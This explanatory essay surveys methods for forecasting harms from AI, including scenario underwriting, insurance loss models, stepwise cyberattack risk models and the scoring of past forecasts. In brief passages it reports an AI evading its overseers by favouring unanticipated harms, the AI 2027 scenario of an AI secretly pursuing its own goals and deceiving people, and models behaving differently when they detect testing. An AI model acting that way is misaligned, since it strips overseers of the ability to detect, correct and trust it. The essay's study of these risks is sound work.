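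Lohn proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. Suppose someone can see only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. They know that at least one of the six faces has a star and that at most four do. Lohn calls the corresponding figures, 1/6 and 4/6, the belief and the plausibility of rolling a star. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces resembled the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3, which doesn't show how little they know.

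Experts could likewise divide their confidence among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. An expert who reports 25 percent, 75 percent and zero has firm reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely. Another who reports 0.1 percent, 0.3 percent and 99.6 percent has almost no evidence either way. Both answers give a probability of 25 percent, because a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe. A government that hears only "25 percent" cannot tell whether to prepare for a well-understood danger or pay for research into a poorly understood one.

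## Scenarios, risk models and insurance methods

Experts can give probabilities only for events someone thinks to ask them about, and insurers' records cover only past events. In July 2026, the cyber insurer Resilience (2026) reported no losses in the first half of the year from attacks specific to AI, such as the misuse of AI agents, although it thought AI was making ordinary attacks more effective. By September, AI-assisted attacks were rising sharply, which someone relying on the claims record would not have predicted. Forecasters therefore also use invented scenarios, models of how an attack unfolds, and methods that insurers developed for unprecedented disasters.

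### Events nobody has imagined

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. A car insurer faces risk because it has records of millions of accidents. A government worried about an AI-assisted blackout during a war can describe the event but has no comparable cases from which to estimate its probability, so it faces uncertainty. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty" for a worse position, in which people cannot even list the possible events.

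In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasters of advanced AI are in a worse position than drug regulators. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient.

When people don't know how bad an event could be, they often treat the worst past event as the worst possible one. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. Engineers originally designed Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached nearby in 1960. The wave that flooded the plant in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

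Even if a danger never changes, there is a 50% chance that the worst year of the next ten will be worse than any of the last ten, because the worst of all twenty years is equally likely to fall in either decade. If the danger is growing, the chance is higher. For example, the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, reports that median yearly losses from cyber incidents rose about 15-fold in 15 years.

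### Separating the story from the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They want to move events out of the last group before they occur, and propose a procedure for doing so:

1. One group, perhaps at a government agency or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and in which order.
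2. A separate group of underwriters, people with experience of pricing insurance, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The first group adds up the estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. It then writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The procedure has a precedent in the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. In a 2024 data request, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in a hypothetical car bombing in Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the minute of the explosion, the amount of explosive and radioactive material, and the wind direction. These details let an insurer look up which of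 its clients' buildings lie in the path of the fallout.

The programme asked for estimates of the losses from an attack but not of its probability, so it is a precedent only for estimating losses. Estimating probability is harder because a bomb on a particular corner at a particular minute has practically no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to judge the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. They will understate the danger if the class is too narrow, and may count the same danger twice if two scenarios belong to the same class. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details an underwriter needs.

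Separating the writers from the underwriters should guard against both complacency and panic, because the writers have to think of terrible events but the underwriters can judge them extremely unlikely. This works only if the underwriters stay sceptical. Carpenter and colleagues accept that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the procedure could trigger an unnecessary ban.

A story without an estimate can also be useful if it contains a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison for an attack on the New York subway. Monitoring the AI for such requests could alert the police before the attack.

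### Adding up losses

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson process:

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

X(*t*) is the total loss from one kind of catastrophe over *t* years, N(*t*) is the number of events in that time, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from the individual events. "Poisson" means that events occur independently at a constant average rate, λ per year. "Compound" means that the size of each loss is random too. If the average loss per event is ξ, the expected total is λ × *t* × ξ.

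Suppose a type of cyberattack succeeds once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. If 80 percent of these attacks cost $1 billion and 20 percent cost $11 billion, the average cost is $3 billion. The expected loss over ten years is then 0.2 × 10 × $3 billion, or $6 billion. A decade with two small attacks and one large one would cost $13 billion, and there is a 14 percent chance of no attacks in a decade. The standard deviation of the ten-year total is about $7 billion, more than the expected loss.

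Now a group of writers imagines a new kind of attack. The underwriters give it a 1 percent chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. Over the decade, the attack adds $10 billion (0.01 × 10 × $100 billion) to the expected loss, raising it from $6 billion to $16 billion. An analyst who relies on past events will miss this $10 billion unless they happen to think of the same attack. If there is a 30 percent chance that they do, their estimate will be too low by an average of $7 billion (70 percent of $10 billion).

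Carpenter and colleagues prove this in general. The analyst's average shortfall per year is (1 − π)λξ, where π is the chance of thinking of the event without the exercise, and λ and ξ are the underwriters' estimates. They also prove that such an analyst understates how widely losses could vary, and that the exercise helps most in its early rounds, before other people begin to think of the same dangers.

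These proofs measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the real risk, so they do not show that the exercise brings anyone closer to the truth. They assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. If the true chance of the imagined attack is 0.01 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the correct ten-year figure is $6.1 billion, and the analyst who never thought of the attack is much closer than the underwriters. The underwriters would probably never learn that their estimate was too high, because the attack would almost certainly not happen.

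The assumption that harmful events occur independently and at a constant rate is also doubtful. Attacks cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and a blackout can set off a financial crisis. Carpenter and colleagues say that a more complicated model could allow for this. They also warn that an AI system trying to evade its overseers might favour harmful acts that nobody has written about, so some scenarios should stay secret. Criminals could also learn from published scenarios. The total always leaves out harms that nobody has imagined, and a long list of priced disasters may make people forget that.

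### Splitting an attack into steps

Many harms from AI would be familiar crimes made easier, so a forecaster can start from the crime and ask which of its steps AI changes. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly loss from each as:

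attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The estimate for each step assumes that the attacker has already completed the one before. This example uses invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
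| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the data | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $324 million |

The loss more than triples, although no single number rises by more than half. A defender can also see which step stops the most attacks. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI, compared the steps of a ransomware attack on a small company and found that the main obstacles changed as AI improved. Attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher access rights than at moving to other computers on the network, but the reverse was true for attackers with the best AI of late 2025.

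### Where the inputs come from

The numbers for attacks without AI come from threat reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert checked each set. To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts what each number would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. The method also gives estimates for AI systems that do not exist yet.

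The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a range for the total loss. Modelling one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

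For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by playing five invented experts with different backgrounds. Claude and the human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the risk model multiplies these numbers, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total loss could be more than ten times Claude's.

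In a similar test on ransomware, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that two panels of simulated experts predicted that AI would lower the ransom. Human experts also made odd choices, including one of the nine who gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Agreement between people and language models would not prove either group right, because nobody has measured the true values.

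For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It fell for espionage by the most capable state hackers and for ransomware against large companies. The language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall looks like an artefact, because the model also gave narrower ranges than the original figures had. This removed some of the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

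*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, applies a similar method to programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI concluded that the main obstacle to building such a worm is finding flaws in widely used software that let it spread without anyone clicking on anything. It then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI made that ability widely available. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. These forecasts assume that AI provides the ability and do not account for how likely that is.

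The baseline level of a harm can be as uncertain as AI's effect on it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10 percent increase could therefore add anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

### What stepwise models leave out

SaferAI models the main factors as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. But more criminals will try attacks that have become profitable, and victims who lose a lot of money will improve their security. If AI doubles the success rate and the profits then double the number of attackers, losses quadruple. If companies respond by halving the success rate again, losses fall back to only double their original level.

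A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that experts would do better to estimate total damage directly, because they would take such reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead each expert to imagine a different situation. It cited older research in favour of breaking estimates down, but conceded that recombining them might lose any accuracy gained. The commenter's objection is strong for forecasting total losses, since precise estimates of each step are little use if the model omits the most important response. The stepwise method is better for deciding where a defender should spend money. SaferAI would like to compare the two methods in practice.

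The connections between factors are also hard to model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and someone has to estimate each relationship. The main alternative to SaferAI's approach maps how attackers, defences and AI abilities affect one another. It handles many dependencies but in its standard form cannot represent feedback loops.

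Testing the models against events is also becoming harder, because AI's contribution is difficult to isolate once most attackers use it. Meanwhile, other researchers may reuse the early estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied SaferAI's ransomware figures to a different kind of attack, in which the important steps differ. It calls the result a placeholder and describes its total as an upper bound because it leaves out AI's benefits for defenders. A reader who sees only the final number would miss both caveats.

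SaferAI defends publishing rough numbers by citing the history of nuclear safety. In 1975, an American study made the first systematic estimates of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators were preparing for, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults. The comparison supports using rough estimates to find weak points, but gives less support to estimates of total risk, because a reactor has known parts and no opponent who changes tactics.

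### Stories and war games

Some forecasters write scenarios about whole societies instead of single attacks. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI agents do a growing share of its research. China steals one of its models, and the race between the two countries leaves little time for safety work. By autumn 2027, the company's best AI outperforms every human researcher and secretly pursues its own goals. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safer, but a small group of officials and executives gains enormous power.

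A story like this shows how separate developments could combine, which is hard to do with a list of risks. It also lets critics name the step they find implausible. For instance, someone might accept that AI will speed up research but doubt that a government would let a race continue after learning that the AI was deceiving people.

In a war game, several people play the decision-makers, so the outcome can surprise the game's designers. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 such games while preparing its scenario. These games, like RAND's game about autonomous weapons, can show that an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is.

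Role-playing can provide stronger evidence if it includes a comparison group. In another RAND study, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss, teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The model made little difference to how workable the plans were. That result applies to the much weaker models of the time, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found something more dangerous.

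The main objection to detailed stories is that they seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it can also make the story easier to believe. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of an event in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first.

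A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true. Its outcome may be more likely than that, because other sequences of events could also lead to it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals the model, but a dangerous race could happen without that theft. Forecasters can limit the effect of a story's vividness by estimating the chance of the outcome before reading the story, or by writing several stories with different endings. Carpenter and colleagues' separate underwriters serve the same purpose, but they also read the story, so its vividness can still affect them.

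### Commitments tied to capabilities

A company or government can also prepare for a harm without predicting when it will come. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take specific precautions if its AI reaches a given capability, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed such commitments in 2024, gave the example of a model that could advise a terrorist as well as an expert in chemical or biological weapons could. If tests show that a model can do this, the developer must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it.

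In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyberattacks at that time, to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the two models are equally dangerous, restricting one mainly delays attackers until they can get the other.

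Capability thresholds can miss harm. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who measures only capability cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. Thresholds are also often vague. One of OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which leaves room to argue about what counts as meaningful. Jackson and colleagues add that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

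Developers also have to make assumptions about who will misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, advises them to state which skills, tools and resources an attack would require. Such assumptions can suddenly become outdated, as those about attackers' skill did when ARTEX became available. No test of a single model will reveal harms that build up across many deployments.

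### Early-warning signs

An early-warning sign is a measurement that should change before the harm arrives, such as a benchmark score, the price of a hacking tool or the number of failed attacks. It helps only if it leaves enough time to act. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

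If a dangerous level is three doublings away, the first estimate leaves 24 months and the second leaves 14. A government that needs 18 months to secure its hospitals would have enough time only if the first estimate is right. Starting when the warning sign first changes would be safer, though it would mean acting on some false alarms.

An indicator can also measure the wrong link in the chain of effects, as capability scores did before the release of ARTEX. Forecasters would miss less by watching several links at once, including the price and availability of tools.

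### Helping society adapt

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the assumption that a dangerous capability already exists and is spreading. They expect this to become common because training costs fall. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can build such systems, limits on developers become harder to enforce. The paper therefore looks for ways to reduce the damage at three later points:

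| | Election manipulation | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make interference a crime; check that social media accounts belong to people | Detect intrusions better; agree on prosecutions across borders |
| Defend against it | Run public awareness campaigns; show where content comes from | Use AI in defence; share information about attacks |
| Remedy the damage | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the election again | Keep backup systems and repair plans; compensate victims |

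Many of these measures are useful regardless of timing, and some also help against events nobody has imagined. A bank that can process payments by hand for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty software update or a cause missing from every scenario, because staff can use the backup whatever made the payment system fail.

However, adaptation costs money every year, and competition pushes companies to give up their backups. It can also create new dangers. Checking that every social media account belongs to a person would make it harder to run thousands of fake ones, but it could also let a government identify its anonymous critics. Criminals adapt in turn, as the Greek phone fraudsters did. Some harms can't be remedied afterwards. A country can rerun a manipulated election if its courts and officials still function, but not if the winner has already replaced them.

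## How past forecasts compare with events

Governments would like to know how often earlier warnings came true, because preparing for a harm costs money even if it never happens. Forecasters have a fairly long record of predicting what AI can do, and most of them underestimated it. There is much less evidence about their forecasts of harm, and it does not show as clear a tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

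### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score described earlier squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Around the start of 2025, a survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with what happened:

| OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Raised in 2025? | Brier score |
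|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Acting autonomously, low to medium | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives scores of 0.107 to 0.126 for the combined forecasts on Metaculus. Three questions about one company are far too few to judge the respondents.

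If the median forecast for weapons had been 1 percent instead of 30, the Brier score would have doubled to 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty would have almost quadrupled, from 1.2 to 4.6. The blogger accelxr warns in *Automated Oracle* that one such error can dominate the result when there are few questions, so cautious forecasters may hedge toward 50 percent.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a market that rates every sports team's chance of winning at 50 percent. In a sport without draws, the market would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the winner. Its Brier score would be 0.25, whereas a market that gave one team a 100 percent chance in each game and was wrong once in 100 games would have a better score of 0.01.

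### Forecasts of what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

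Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

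Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

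Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better on AI:

| Test | Score when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A fifth forecast, on machine-learning research, was almost exactly right. The largest error was on hacking, the skill in the table with the most obvious criminal use. Many respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The respondents were also unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet they forecast that the leading AI companies would have $16 billion in revenue by the end of the year, about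 half the actual $30.4 billion.

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

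Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five of them by September and marked four as misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies who expected too much, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. An older survey of 352 AI researchers showed no clear bias. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

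Some of the apparent pessimism comes from scoring forecasts too soon. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 milestones a 50 percent chance of happening at any time in the next ten years. After two years about ten have happened but none can yet have failed, so every forecast that can be scored has come true and the 50 percent estimates seem too low. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in Metaculus data, where 35 early events out of 2,018 raised the measured frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points. Todd's review may have the same bias, because by October AI could already have exceeded a forecast for the end of 2026 but could not yet have fallen short of one. Test scores on a fixed date, like those in the table, don't have this problem, and they too were more often above the forecast than below it.

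In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group made this change even though, by Todd's account, events had progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

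### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It drew on a survey of about 1,500 experts and pointed to AI and the many elections due in that period. Within two weeks, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily.

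Later studies found little sign that AI fakes had decided any election that year. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence of a measurable effect on the American result, although it said this was mainly because data on voters' behaviour were lacking. Meta reported that AI material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 political uses of AI and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

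Three misinformation researchers, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, predicted much of this in October 2023. They argued that fears about AI were overblown because false information was already plentiful and few people sought it out, so more of it would make little difference. Their forecast has been more accurate than the warnings. The 2026 midterms have involved far more AI material but have not clearly disproved the forecast.

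Whether the warnings were wrong depends partly on their wording. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing among other things the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. Most of the public evidence concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, not fabricated videos. A forecast that a court would annul a national election and mention AI in its reasons would therefore have been correct, but on the evidence so far, a forecast that a deepfake would change who won would not.

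### Fraud, cyberattacks and jobs

Few other warnings about AI or cybercrime are precise enough to check. These are some that are, along with two forecasts that little would happen:

| Forecast | What has happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and hire them | Too high |
| 2020: cybercrime will cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025 | Roughly $0.5 trillion, by one estimate | Too high |
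| January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Clear rise from September 2026 | Right, perhaps early |
| 2024: AI could raise US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027 | $20.9 billion in 2025 | Close so far |
| 2025: 30 percent chance that OpenAI will raise its weapons rating to "high" | It did | Too low |
| 2025: no large effect on employment by late 2026 | None visible | Right |

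The consulting firm Deloitte forecast that fraud losses would grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At a steady growth rate, losses would have been about $22 billion in 2025, only 6 percent more than the FBI counted. To reach $40 billion, they would now have to nearly double in two years, which is faster than they have been growing. Deloitte's starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime, so even if losses matched the forecast exactly, that would not show how much of the increase AI caused.

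The $10.5 trillion forecast, by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, is about 20 times the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* and ten times the top of that estimate's range. The firm also counts losses such as lost productivity and damage to reputation, but this broader definition seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast about cyberattacks covered two years. At the end of that period, Bengio and colleagues still considered AI's effect on the number and severity of attacks uncertain. Ten months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. The forecast may have predicted the rise less than a year too early, or the rise may have come on time but no one could measure it.

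Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was partly a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so AI's skill at one task did not make them redundant. Todd and most other forecasters were more cautious about jobs. They expected the economy to carry on much as normal until now, and it has.

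### Whether harm forecasts run too high

Counting the election warnings, three of these seven forecasts were too high, one was too low and three were about right. That is too few cases to show that harm forecasts generally run too high. If errors in each direction were equally likely, at least three out of four would still be too high 31 percent of the time. The cases are also hand-picked, and the one forecast that was too low concerned a company's rating of a danger rather than actual harm.

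In a much larger study, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analysed about a million forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets and found them well calibrated overall. This did not surprise the economist Alex Tabarrok (*Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026). But NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms consistently overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chance of those involving elections. The overestimates fit the idea that people expect too much harm. However, the platforms also overestimated the chance of technological events, the opposite of what happened with AI benchmarks. The technology questions presumably cover much more than AI, as the tournament's climate questions did.

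Harm forecasts based only on what AI can do are still likely to run too high, because harm requires every step of the effect chain. If a dangerous capability exists and each of the four later steps has a 70 percent chance of going badly, the probability of harm is only 24 percent (0.7⁴). Someone who assumes that the capability guarantees harm would overestimate that probability about fourfold.

Lists of past warnings also make people look more alarmist than they were, because they include predicted harms that never happened but leave out harms that nobody predicted.

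### Why harm forecasts are hard to score

Many warnings are only claims that something "could" happen, which no outcome can disprove. Even a clear question can become impossible to resolve. The AI Digest survey also included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the category most relevant to elections, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers.

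Forecasters may not live to see whether their predictions about distant harms were right. On its long-run questions, the 2022 tournament therefore rewarded people for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters, a method that *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) calls "reciprocal scoring". This gives people a reason to take the questions seriously, but it measures agreement, and a whole group can be wrong. A good record on short-run questions also cannot settle who is right about the long run. In the tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

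Scores barely separate forecasts of rare events. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If no catastrophe happens, someone who said 1 percent will score almost as well. Rules that predict no change do well for the same reason, and would be wrong only in the year a catastrophe happened.

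A warning can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 harms a 40 percent chance if nobody acts, and their warnings prompt governments to halve those chances. About 20 of the harms then happen, and the forecasts look twice as high as they should have been. This may have happened to some extent in 2024. After the New Hampshire calls, American regulators ruled that automated calls using AI voices were illegal without consent, and 20 technology companies agreed to work against election deepfakes. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American vote, though many of those requests were probably jokes.

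Warnings about AI fakes can also do harm, because once voters expect fakes everywhere, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

### The year 2000 computer bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals might fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the warnings prevented a disaster.

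The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the money spent on preventing Y2K failures was wasted. Countries such as Italy did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, as did many small businesses, yet they also had few serious problems. On this view, repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs, replies that engineers found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. Countries that did little depended less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. Some uncorrected faults did damage. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and understated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

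Both arguments are probably right about different systems. Italy's experience is good evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had made repairs.

Engineers in 1999 could test a warning before acting on it by setting the clock forward on a copy of a program to see whether it failed. They also knew what date the harm would come. Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without the new rules on AI calls, so it is much harder to tell whether those warnings were mistaken or helped prevent some of the harm.
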